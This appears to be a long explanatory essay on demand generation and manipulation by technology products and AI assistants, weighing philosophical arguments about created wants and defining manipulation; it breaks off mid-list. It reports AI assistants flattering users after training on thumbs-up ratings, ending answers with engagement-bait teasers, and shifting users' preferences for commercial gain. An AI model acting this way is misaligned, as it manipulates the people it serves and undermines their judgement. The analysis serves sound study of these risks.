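# Demand generation and manipulation by technology products

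## The argument and its terms

Demand generation means making people want a product, rather than finding people who already want it. Sellers have always practised it, and the complaint against it is old. In the 1950s the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The complaint has revived with software that chooses what to show or say next to each person, and that its makers tune to increase measures such as time spent, ratings or sales. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that works on preventing harm from AI systems, now treat steering people's wants as part of their subject. One recent name for the worry is "preference laundering", which *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses for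 a system that appears to serve a user's wishes while, over many conversations, shifting them in directions that bring somebody money or political advantage.

### One question, four replies

Suppose Maya sleeps badly and asks an AI assistant what she can do about it. She might get any of these replies.

- Reply A answers the question. Get up at the same hour every day, drink no coffee after lunch, keep the bedroom dark.
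- Reply B gives the same answer and also mentions an effective method that Maya had never heard of. She now wants to try it.
- Reply C recommends a paid sleep app, and Maya now wants the app. Its maker pays the company that owns the assistant.
- Reply D answers the question and ends with a teaser for something she has not asked about. So does the next answer, and the one after that. Some weeks later Maya opens the assistant every night, and what she wants is the chat itself.

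Replies B, C and D all leave Maya wanting something she did not want when she began to type, but only some of them look wrong. Hardly anyone would object to Reply B, since good advice consists mostly of telling people about things that would help them. Reply C makes many people uneasy, though how uneasy probably depends on whether the reply discloses the payment and whether the app works, which the example does not specify. Reply D is odder because each answer may be accurate and Maya may enjoy every evening of it, yet she ends up discussing sleep with a machine at midnight instead of sleeping.

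Part of the difference is how the new want relates to the wants Maya already had. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on psychology and economics to sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants such as comfort or relief, instrumental goals (the means to some outcome), identity, and values. The method in Reply B is a means to a goal Maya already had, and so is the app in Reply C, if it works. The nightly chat is a short-term want that competes with the sleep she asked about.

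Something close to Reply D happened in March 2026. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, the writer describes asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, about heart valve replacement. The answer was complete and came with helpful pictures. Below it, ChatGPT listed other things it could explain, including which famous people had had the operation. Other users complained, and according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT's Teaser-Style Follow-Ups*, OpenAI soon promised in its release notes that there would be fewer "you'll never believe"-style endings.

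The available evidence suggests that OpenAI did not train its models to keep people talking. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post by a researcher about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports tests of the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. A question about raking a yard, which had reliably drawn teasers, drew none in 450 runs. A wider sample of questions drew none in 864 runs on eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The author concluded that a change in the instructions had probably caused the teasers, perhaps by accident. The tests counted plain offers to do related work separately, and these were common. GPT-5.4 mini made one in 70.6% of its answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 6.3%. Such an offer could lead to Reply B or Reply D, and its wording may not show which.

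Teasers are a crude device, and users can come to want the assistant's company without them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) presents evidence that the choice of an AI system's personality can by itself induce demand for future AI companionship and shift users' view of the system from tool to friend.

### Wants and demand

A want, or preference, is a disposition to choose one thing over another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines preference more widely, as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something. The narrower definition suits this topic because choices are most of what a product can record.

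A created want is one that the person would not have had without the influence of the product or its seller. The test compares Maya as she is with Maya as she would have been with Reply A alone. Nobody can observe the second Maya, so created wants are hard to count. A created want need not be false, harmful or intended by anyone.

People also have wants about their wants, which philosophers call second-order desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish to be rid of the craving. Franklin and colleagues add preferences about how one's preferences form. Someone might be content to like a brand of coffee and still resent the trick that got him to like it. Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of having a want or of how it arose.

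These terms allow a tighter definition of demand generation as the production of created wants for something that the producer, or whoever pays the producer, supplies. Marketers draw a similar line. *How Do Demand Creation and Demand Capture Differ?*, a guide from the marketing firm Pedowitz Group, distinguishes building awareness and preference before buyers are shopping from winning over buyers who already know their problem and are looking for a solution. Trade usage is loose, though, and EBSCO's *Demand Generation* describes a strategy commonly aimed at bringing traffic to a company's website. Under the tighter definition, Reply B creates a want without generating demand, provided that nobody behind the assistant sells the method. Reply C generates demand for a paying third party's app, and Reply D generates demand for the assistant itself.

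Economists have long disagreed about how advertising raises demand. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2007) groups the founding literature into three views, which are roughly that advertising changes people's tastes (the persuasive view), that it tells them what is for sale (the informative view), and that it is itself a good they consume alongside the product (the complementary view).

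### The products and their training

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, messages sent and return visits. An attention-maximising product is one that its makers design or tune to increase engagement. Many such products contain a recommender system, software that chooses which items to show each user, usually by predicted engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes this process as a loop. The system shows a list of items, the user picks one, and the system uses the record of all lists and picks so far to compose the next list. The user's preferences can shift during this process, and later picks then reflect the shifted preferences.

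An AI assistant is a conversational system that answers questions and carries out tasks for a user. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines an assistant more strictly, as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out actions on the user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations. "Function" here means what the developers intend the agent to do, and the definition deliberately includes no moral test. A system that gives Reply C is therefore still an assistant, even if it serves Maya badly. Whether it is malfunctioning depends partly on what she expects of it, and a user who expects advertisements is less likely to be surprised by them than one who thinks she is getting disinterested advice.

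Developers shape how an assistant answers partly through reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The company starts with a model that has already learned from text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then gives the model a prompt, has it produce responses, and scores each one using a set of reward signals. It updates the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

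When a model is trained on human ratings, some of its score comes from people's judgments of its answers. The raters may be paid workers who compare two answers, or users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Since people cannot rate every response that training produces, developers often train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the score. In either case, the update depends only on the score, so training reinforces a flattering answer as strongly as a correct one if both get the same score.

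### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument that want-steering is a safety concern runs as follows.

1. Technology products give people wants that they would not otherwise have had.
2. They do so because created wants raise a measured objective, such as time spent, ratings or sales.
3. Some of these wants arise in ways that get round the person's judgement, or are wants that the person would not endorse.
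4. Satisfied wants are the evidence by which makers and users judge products, so a product that changes wants and then satisfies them looks like a success, and the change hides itself.
5. This happens at great scale.

Therefore, the steering of wants by technology products is a safety concern.

Premise 1 is a modest claim, and Reply B is enough to make it true of Maya. It matters mainly because so much technical work leaves it out. Kanwal and Tran observe that most approaches to AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act as people want, treat preferences as fixed targets to infer and satisfy. A critic would deny that extra demand shows any change in people's underlying wants. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, the economist Gary Becker holds that an advertisement raises demand for a product without changing tastes, in the same way that one good raises demand for another that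 goes with it.

The "because" in premise 2 covers two situations. A manager may choose a design knowing that it brings people back, or a training process may reinforce whatever raises the score without anyone choosing the result. A critic would deny that the measured objective is the cause, or that it is the objective at all. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also says that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and return visits are a form of engagement.

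The argument's moral force depends mostly on premise 3, which joins two claims with an "or". One concerns manipulation, meaning influence short of coercion that degrades or bypasses a person's judgement. The other concerns endorsement. Manipulation and endorsement can vary independently. Maya might be glad, a year later, to have an app that a misleading reply got her to buy, or she might regret a nightly habit that she took up knowingly. A critic would deny that such cases are common or that the influence is strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two philosophical defences of advertising that take this line. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips argued in 1997 that some advertising does but that its critics vastly overestimate its power.

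Carroll and colleagues give the clearest statement of premise 4. They point out that standard engagement metrics assign no value, good or bad, to a change in preferences. A system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as the user stayed engaged. After some weeks of Reply D, Maya keeps returning and seems content, so by these metrics the product is performing well.

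An update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 shows part of the mechanism. OpenAI later explained that the update included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became markedly sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts and urging them to act impulsively. Before release, the automated evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, then began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The case only partly matches premise 4, because the users' approval concealed flattery rather than a changed want, and concealed it only briefly.

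A critic of premise 4 would deny that users' approval is so easy to win. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who got a more sycophantic model than the ordinary one rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. The differences are tiny, and the last is statistically weak, but they go against the idea that users reward flattery.

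Premise 5 is why a nuisance to one person might also matter to a society. A critic would deny that wide reach implies a large effect, and can fairly say that the size of the effect was unknown for a long time. Carroll and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Someone could also accept all five premises but reject the conclusion. On this view, the problem is real but belongs under consumer protection or commercial ethics, and "safety" should mean protection from injury.

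## Whether a created want counts for less

Critics of the sleep app in Reply C or the nightly chat in Reply D will probably say that Maya never really wanted it, because the product created the want. This objection assumes that a want counts for less if someone else created it. Economists and philosophers have argued over that assumption since the 1950s, mostly using advertising as their example. The assumption is wrong as stated, but a narrower version of it is correct.

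### Galbraith's dependence effect

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), Galbraith argued against economists who held that wants do not become less urgent as people grow richer. If they are right, a rich country has as much reason to produce more as a poor one. Galbraith found the view absurd but admitted that he could not disprove it, since nobody can show for certain that hunger hurts more than envy of a neighbour's new car. So he asked where the wants came from.

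1. The case for producing more rests on the urgency of the wants that the goods will satisfy.
2. A want is urgent only if it is original with the person who has it.
3. As a society grows richer, the process of production creates more and more of its wants.
4. Therefore the urgency of those wants cannot justify the production that creates them.

Galbraith calls the third step the dependence effect, and he describes two ways it comes about. One is emulation, as when a family buys a car and the neighbours start to want one. The other is advertising and salesmanship, which producers use to create new wants deliberately. His evidence that advertising creates wants is mostly the amount spent on it. The fortieth-anniversary edition puts total advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987, and Galbraith thought such sums too big for a theory of demand to ignore. The spending shows that sellers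 believe in advertising but, as Galbraith partly conceded, not how much of that advertising creates wants, because a firm could spend the same money telling people who already want a car which ones are for sale.

Step 2 is the weak one, and Galbraith's most famous image counts against it. He imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him sometimes with a passion for silk shirts and sometimes for kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. These wants are ridiculous and don't originate with the man, yet Galbraith thinks there would be every reason to applaud the effort to find him the goods. Galbraith has doubts only if the man bred the demons himself and each attempt to satisfy them stirs them to greater efforts, in which case the man might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

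So the image supports only the narrow claim that satisfying wants does not count in a process's favor if the same process keeps producing them. It does not show that a want must be original to be urgent. Galbraith concedes this elsewhere in the chapter, when he says there can be an admirable case for satisfying wants even if their origins are bizarre, frivolous or immoral.

Another of his examples makes the point more clearly, perhaps more clearly than he intended. A humanitarian collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. The injured pedestrians' need for those beds counts no less because the doctor caused it. But the doctor cannot cite the full beds as proof that he does good, and the obvious remedy is to take away his car rather than build a bigger hospital.

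Galbraith formally concludes only that economists can no longer assume people are better off at a higher level of production, since higher production may bring more wants along with more goods. He also argues, less convincingly, that a want advertising can produce cannot be very urgent, because a hungry man needs nobody to tell him about food. But many people with high blood pressure don't know they have it until somebody measures it, so they do need to be told. And a smoker's craving can be as pressing as hunger, even though a seller may have helped create it.

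### Hayek's reply and what survives it

Friedrich Hayek, an economist and defender of free markets, accepted in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that society creates most wants, but denied that this shows anything about their importance. He thought that innate wants probably stop at food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. If being learned made a want unimportant, he argued, all of culture would be unimportant. His best example is literature. Nobody felt a need for novels before anyone wrote them, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope was not original with him. Schools even try to give children a taste for literature, and employ writers to help. Producing literature therefore creates the want it satisfies, as Galbraith says, but hardly anyone counts this against literature.

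Hayek had another reply, about power. He noticed that Galbraith's phrases, such as wants being the "fruit" of production, hint that producers determine what people want without quite asserting it. Producers certainly try. But each of them works against the others, and together they make up only one part of the surroundings that shape a person's tastes. Even a consumer who faced a single producer would soon, Hayek thought, take more notice of what his fellows were doing. He then made a concession: if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity. Hayek took it as plain that no producer can. He offered no measurements, any more than Galbraith had, and whether some product now comes near to it is an empirical question. (Some of his impatience is political. Galbraith wanted more of the national income to go to public services, and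 Hayek took the whole argument for the latest version of socialism.)

The literature example refutes step 2, but it does less damage to the example of the doctor, because it is easy to confuse two comparisons. The first is between Maya wanting the sleep app and having it, and Maya wanting it and going without. Having it is better, at least by her own judgment, and this is as true of a created want as of any other. The second is between Maya wanting the app and having it, and Maya never having heard of it. Here her satisfaction settles nothing, since if she had never heard of the app, she would have no unsatisfied want for it either. The app's maker needs some other reason to think she is better off, for instance that she sleeps longer. Defenders of literature have many such reasons, including that novels give pleasure and acquaint people with lives unlike their own. So Hayek is right that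 literature survives the argument, but it does so because of these benefits of reading, and the fact that it meets a demand for itself adds little.

The remaining part of Galbraith's complaint concerns evidence. A producer who creates a want and profits from filling it cannot cite the satisfied want as proof that the customer benefited. The profit matters because it gives the producer a reason to create the want whether or not the customer gains. A teacher who gives a child a taste for poetry usually lacks this incentive, since the teacher earns nothing from the poems the child later buys. In Maya's case, the complaint applies to Replies C and D but not to Reply B.

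A person can accept this much without sharing Galbraith's politics. The University of Chicago economist Frank Knight had already complained in 1934 that markets tend "to produce wants for goods rather than goods for the satisfaction of wants". In the same passage, which Steedman quotes in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, Knight calls sellers' use of persuasion one of the market system's most fundamental weaknesses.

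### Arrington and Crisp on advertising

If a want's origin alone does not discredit it, the way it was produced may. Two philosophers took opposite views on this in the 1980s, and both argued in terms of autonomy, a person's government of their own life.

In *Advertising and Behavior Control*, Arrington (1982) asked whether three advertising techniques violate autonomy: puffery, repetition and subliminal messages. Puffery means extravagant or suggestive claims, such as a cosmetics range's offer of an "adventure in paradise". Subliminal messages are too brief or too faint to notice. He considered four senses of autonomy, beginning with whether the desires these techniques produce are the buyer's own. Following Hayek, he argued that a desire can come from outside a person and still be that person's own. He gave the example of his desires for Burgundy and the music of Erik Satie, which he had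 not always had but which were truly his once he had them.

Arrington holds that a desire is foreign to a person who rejects it, as many kleptomaniacs reject the urge to steal. He disowns one of his own desires, for a steak sauce whose name an advertisement had drilled into his head. But he accepts most of the desires that advertisements give him, citing as evidence that he often buys the same things again "without regret or remorse". He extends this view even to subliminal advertising, because a person's unconscious desires may be perfectly compatible with their conscious ones.

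Arrington treats rationality similarly. A choice is rational if it rests on relevant information, and a person's existing desires determine what is relevant. A buyer who wants to feel adventurous gets what she paid for if a lipstick makes her feel that way, and if it does not, she is unlikely to buy it again. A man who buys a sports car knowing that his family will go hungry as a result acts under compulsion rather than freely, but Arrington thinks only some buyers are like this. To control another person's act, someone must intend to supply all the missing conditions for it. Advertisers mostly do not intend this, because they count on desires for youth, power or adventure that their audience already has.

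*Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (Crisp 1987) goes through the same headings and reaches the opposite verdict on each. Crisp accepts an advertisement for a clothes sale that leads a man to buy a jacket because he likes the colour and can afford it. He objects to advertising that ties a product to unconscious desires for power, sex or status. A man who buys hair dye may say that he wants to look younger, but according to Crisp he is moved by a link with power and sex that he has never noticed and could not acknowledge as a good reason, so he has not really decided anything. Crisp adds that many people have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. A want produced by such manipulation will conflict with this desire, however much the person enjoys satisfying it.

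Crisp objects to Arrington's definition of control by imagining an evil genius who has put electrodes in Crisp's brain and makes him dance a jig by exploiting a desire for power he already had. Arrington's definition seems to imply that the genius is not in control, because he relies on an existing desire, and this is hard to believe. Crisp proposes instead that one person controls another by causing them to act for reasons they could not accept as good. This definition distinguishes brainwashing from education, because a student can learn how she came by her beliefs and still hold them, whereas a victim of brainwashing could not.

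The two also disagree about whether a good outcome would excuse the method. The economist Philip Nelson had argued that it does not pay to advertise bad products heavily, so buyers who respond to advertising for silly reasons still end up with the better product. Crisp replies that this works only if people judge a product on its merits before buying it again, and that persuasive advertising prevents them from doing so. Even if it worked, buyers would lose some autonomy. Crisp is confident that you would refuse to let someone run your life, even if he proved that he could give you more of everything you value except autonomy. Probably most people would refuse to hand over a whole life, but it is less clear that they would object as much to losing autonomy over a small purchase such as a lipstick.

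I think most readers would agree that Crisp has the stronger argument about control, but he does much less to show that actual advertising resembles the electrodes. His most extreme example, which Arrington also uses, is a New Jersey cinema that supposedly sold more ice cream by flashing messages onto the screen too quickly for anyone to see. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, reports that every attempt to repeat the result has failed and that the study was a hoax. Crisp also suggests that cosmetics advertisements would fail if they stated their appeal openly, by asking people whether they have a feeling of adventure and telling them to use this brand. They might, but this is a guess, and plenty of people knowingly buy handbags for the status.

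Arrington takes repeat purchases to show that buyers accept their desires. Crisp answers that they might equally show how well the advertising has worked. He goes further, suggesting that if someone claims not to mind manipulation, the lack of concern may itself be evidence of profound manipulation.

### Four tests of ownership

The dispute depends on what makes a want a person's own. Four answers are clear enough to test on cases. A want may be a person's own because she approves of having it, because she does not object to its history once she learns it, because it survives informed reflection, or because she endorses it later.

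Four cases pose problems for these tests. An addict is happy to be addicted. A man whose friends drag him to the opera for years comes to love it. A woman has a child and now cares about little else. A year after Reply D, Maya is glad to have her nightly chat.

The test of approval comes from the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. Frankfurt argued in 1971 that only persons can want some of their desires, rather than others, to move them to act. An unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing that his craving did not move him to, and in an important sense the want is not his. A willing addict has the same craving and is just as unable to resist it, but he approves of it. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get the desire back if it lost its hold on him. Frankfurt concluded that the willing addict's will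 is not free, since he would act on the craving whether or not he approved of it, but that he still takes the drug of his own free will. Sripada (2017) explains in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that philosophers find the pair useful because neither addict controls what he does, and they differ only in whether the act expresses the self.

The approval test singles out the version of Maya who opens the assistant every night and wishes that she did not. But the four people above, including the addict, all approve of their wants, so they all pass, regardless of where their approval came from. The test also threatens to lead to an infinite regress, because if a desire needs the backing of a second desire, the second would seem to need the backing of a third. Frankfurt later tried to stop the regress by arguing that somebody who identifies with a desire wholeheartedly has no reason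 to ask again whether they approve of it. Dworkin in effect admitted that history matters by adding a condition he called procedural independence, under which approval does not count if it results from things like hypnosis or manipulation.

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, argues that whether a desire is a person's own depends mainly on how it developed. He starts from the fact that morality and politics treat a person's values as her own, even though nobody is self-made. His solution, which Aylsworth quotes, has three conditions. The person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains the lack of resistance. The reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

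The opera lover passes the test easily, because he would not mind learning that his taste came from friends with spare tickets. Whether the addict passes depends on facts that Frankfurt's description leaves out, such as whether he began with a surgeon's painkillers or a dealer's free samples, and whether the drug inhibits the reflection that the test requires. The test looks like an improvement on simple approval, since most people would ask about these facts.

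Aylsworth uses Christman's test to correct Crisp. He imagines Ricardo, who tells a news site that he wants to see a wide range of viewpoints but keeps reading the same few partisan outlets. The site shows him advertisements that play on his unconscious desire for sex appeal, and he begins to read widely. Crisp's argument seems to rule this out along with the evil genius case, although his phrase "for no good reason" could allow an exception. Yet Ricardo might not mind if he found out, because he had given the site that aim. Aylsworth compares him to a smoker who asks a hypnotist to make her stop and does not care how.

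Aylsworth thinks his view still condemns the vast majority of manipulative advertising, since few people would accept someone else's profit as a good reason for interfering with their desires. He also allows that Ricardo might be disgusted. Two people with the same history can therefore get different results, and he does not regard this as a defect.

The new parent is a harder case, because it is not obvious which version of her should decide whether she would have resisted the change. At twenty-five, when she valued her freedom and her work above everything, she might have been horrified to learn that in ten years she would talk mostly about naps. At thirty-five she is grateful for the change. Christman's wording refers to the period when the desire was developing, but if the change was gradual, she may never have had a settled view during it. Similarly, Maya might have resisted in the first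 week if somebody had told her where the chat was heading, but might not have in the sixth. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993) extends Christman's account from desires to values and character traits, so the standards by which Maya judges her habit would also need an acceptable history. That seems right in principle, but in practice she would need some further standard by which to judge those standards.

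Another approach is to ask whether a person would still have the want if better informed, regardless of how it arose. The philosopher David Braybrooke argued that "I want x" is always open to revision, because consumers with more objective information, less muddled values and a wider set of choices might want something quite different. Arrington thought this empty. He argued that people would want different things if they and the world were different, just as nobody would want shelter in a tropical paradise.

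That argument overlooks a difference, at least for information. Moving Maya to a tropical island would change her circumstances, whereas telling her that the app's maker pays the assistant's owner changes only what she knows about her current situation. If her want for the app then disappears, it depended on her ignorance. Arrington's stronger point is that nobody ever chooses with all the facts, and that what a person already wants determines which facts are relevant.

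Richard Brandt gave the test its most exact form in 1979. He proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A willing addict's craving may pass this test for the bad reason that facts have no effect on it. Opera raises a different problem, because someone can read the plots and study the scores without knowing what it is like to love it. Their informed decision that opera is not worth the trouble may therefore be less informed than it looks.

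L. A. Paul generalized this difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way, and some change what people care about. Having a child may do both. A childless woman cannot know beforehand what it will be like for her, and even if she could, she would have to choose between judging by her present preferences and judging by the ones she will acquire. (Specifying an objective for a system whose users' preferences change involves the same choice.) Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover who she will become. Critics reply that she could go by how similar people have fared. They may be right about how to choose, but their method replaces the test of whether the want survives her own reflection.

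The test is much easier to apply to Maya's habit than to parenthood, which is encouraging for its use on products. The relevant facts are how many hours she spends on the chat, how much she sleeps, and how the teasers at the end of each answer benefit the company. She can understand them all without first becoming a different person.

The influences discussed so far add wants, but Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes a process that removes them. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when a person comes, without noticing it, to want only what he can get. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning by experience. Someone who has lived in both the town and the country and prefers the town will still prefer it when a house in the country comes up for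 sale, whereas the fox would probably change his mind about the grapes if he could reach them.

Adaptive preferences matter here because they show that satisfying a person's desires can fail to make them well off even when no seller has shaped those desires. The contented fox has no unsatisfied desire for grapes, but it would be odd to conclude that he has lost nothing. Suppose that Maya started chatting at midnight because her friends had moved away, and that she now says she prefers the assistant to people. She knows all the facts, approves of the preference, and can describe its history truthfully and without embarrassment. Elster's contrast suggests also checking whether the preference changes when a friend moves back, which the other tests leave out.

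### When the influence also produces the approval

Later endorsement is the most natural of the four tests, and probably the one people use most in everyday life. Parents rely on it when they tell a child that she will one day be glad of her piano lessons. It gives the right result for the opera lover and the new parent, neither of whom could have given informed approval in advance. Companies also have more reason to like it than the other tests, since a customer who is glad of her habit seems to settle the question in their favor.

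But a thorough enough influence also produces the endorsement. Crisp's remark about repeat purchases is one version of this point. Aylsworth reports another from Richard Lippke, who argued in 1989 that advertising sells people a whole way of life along with the products. If someone has absorbed from advertising the idea that buying things brings happiness, he will use that idea to judge whether he should want a particular drink, so his approval is sincere but not independent of the advertising.

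If a product also changes how people feel about the habit it creates, their gladness is weaker evidence that the habit is good for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a year 90% of the people whose new habit is good for them say they are glad of it, as do 30% of those whose habit is bad for them. Hearing that someone is glad should then triple one's odds that the habit is good for her. If the product's effect on people's feelings raises those figures to 99% and 90%, hearing it should raise the odds by only a tenth. Maya may be equally sincere in both cases, and the habit may in fact be good for her, but in the second case her saying she is glad is little reason to believe that it is.

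Regret is stronger evidence than contentment. With the second set of figures, only 1% of those who benefit from the habit regret it, against 10% of those it harms, so a person who regrets it in spite of the influence gives fairly strong evidence that something is wrong. By this reasoning, Arrington's steak sauce deserves more attention than all the products he kept buying happily. A company that counts only its contented users would be relying on the weaker evidence.

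Crisp cannot conclude that a person's approval is evidence of manipulation just because it is poor evidence against it. A woman who says that she does not mind manipulation may have been manipulated a great deal, or she may simply not mind, and we cannot tell which from her statement. Parents and opera lovers endorse how they have changed by standards that the change helped to form. If that were enough to discredit a want, it would also discredit the schoolchild's taste for poetry, and Hayek's objection would apply in full.

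Aylsworth describes an attempt by Andrew Sneddon (2001) to avoid this circularity. Sneddon thought that autonomy in its deeper sense requires the capacity to re-examine one's whole conception of a good life, and that consumer advertising damages this capacity by closing off other ways of living. Cunningham (2003) objected that this restricts autonomy to the few people who ask such questions, and that a committed Catholic would fail the test just as a committed shopper would. Aylsworth points out that the objection is a little unfair, since Sneddon requires only the capacity, not its constant use. But the capacity is hard to observe, because someone who never questions her way of life may be unable to, or may have examined it once and been satisfied.

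An easier approach is to look for an opinion that the influence could not have shaped. Ricardo filled in his questionnaire, and the smoker made her request to the hypnotist, before anyone tried to influence them. Maya asked for help with her sleep before she had received any reply. If she still wants to sleep better, she can judge the chat by whether it helps her do so, however she now feels about the chat itself. Spending a few weeks away from the product might also help her judge it.

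The new parent has fewer such resources, and her earlier opinions have no special authority over her present life. If people always deferred to their earlier selves, the man would never have learned to love opera. Still, her endorsement is easier to trust than Maya's in one respect. No company makes money by getting her to approve of loving her child, whereas the assistant's maker gains from Maya's approval whether or not she sleeps.

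## What manipulation is

Crisp's case against persuasive advertising and the third premise of the safety argument both depend on the idea of manipulation. This report has so far defined it roughly as influence, short of coercion, that degrades or bypasses a person's judgement. Philosophers have been trying to improve on that definition since the 1970s and still disagree. Their disagreement matters for products because a usage streak or a well-timed advertisement is manipulation on some definitions and not on others.

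### Coercion, persuasion, deception and nudging

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, begins with two men who want money from a woman called Valerie. Cody threatens to kill her unless she hands it over, which is coercion. Rick, a charity worker, points out her moral reasons to help people in need, which is rational persuasion. Neither of them manipulates her. According to *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), coercion restricts a person's acceptable options. It leaves the person's judgement intact and even relies on it, since Valerie has to see that losing her money is better than losing her life. Rational persuasion appeals openly to the same judgement.

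Manipulation lies somewhere between argument and threat, but so do many innocent things. Todd gives the example of Jones, who wears cologne on a date in the hope that his date will feel attracted to him without reflecting on why. Few people would call this manipulation. Todd suggests that this is because wearing cologne takes no special knowledge of the other person's psychology, and because anyone who agrees to a date knows that such tactics are part of it. Both reasons are weaker for a product that keeps a detailed record of each user and has no settled customs around its use.

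Deception and manipulation overlap, but a manipulator can tell the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. It is less clear whether every deception is also manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think so, but Todd doubts it. He borrows a case from Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road sends drivers who ask for Pinsk to Minsk, perhaps because he gets a dollar for every car that arrives there. The drivers would feel duped when they found out, but probably not manipulated. Rudinow explained this by saying that the man doesn't change their goal. Todd replies that if the man instead told them an accident had closed the road to Pinsk, he would change their goal but still seem to be only a liar. Todd suspects that manipulation takes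 more sophistication than this, though he does not say how much.

A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word, is a deliberate, subtle influence that leaves every option open and aims to get people to choose better. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging. So is a surgeon who tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, knowing that fewer patients might agree if they heard that 10% die. Nudges are not coercive, but some may be manipulative. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make an influence manipulative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation (March 2026 version). Sellers can use the same mechanisms as nudges without the good intentions. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, cited by Carroll and colleagues, calls this "nudging for profit".

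### Five accounts

The word "bypasses" makes the rough definition either too narrow or too broad. If it means that the target does not deliberate at all, the definition covers hypnosis, and would cover subliminal advertising if that worked, but it excludes guilt trips, whose victims may deliberate for days. If it covers every influence that is not a reason, then gruesome anti-smoking pictures and the suit a candidate wears to an interview count as manipulation. The main accounts are meant to avoid both problems.

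**Hidden influence.** Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. It works by exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. The clearest fit for this account is a case that an Australian newspaper reported in 2017, based on a leaked Facebook document. According to the newspaper, the document described how advertisers could reach users as young as fourteen when they felt insecure or worthless, which Facebook could work out from their posts, pictures and activity. Facebook called the story misleading and said that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves and was not used to target advertisements. If the newspaper was right, a teenager could see an advertisement without knowing that it had reached her then because she felt insecure.

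However, many manipulators hide nothing. A teenager who nags for a new phone is open about what they want and how they are trying to get it. People who are guilt-tripped often know what is happening, but feel guilty anyway and give in. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that people complain about the manipulative advertisements for camping gear that they keep seeing after watching one outdoor documentary. If manipulation were hidden by definition, noticing it would make their complaint false.

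It is a stretch to class a sulking friend with an armed robber, so a defender cannot easily reply that guilt trips are a form of coercion. Nor would it help to say that the manipulator only has to try to hide the influence, because the teenager is not trying to hide anything.

**Trickery.** In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) proposes that a manipulator adjusts the "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion away from their ideal settings. One of his eight cases is a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door. Before long he was lecturing from the hallway, although nobody had told him anything false.

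- A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it when it is relevant.
- A desire should agree with what the person believes she has most reason to do.
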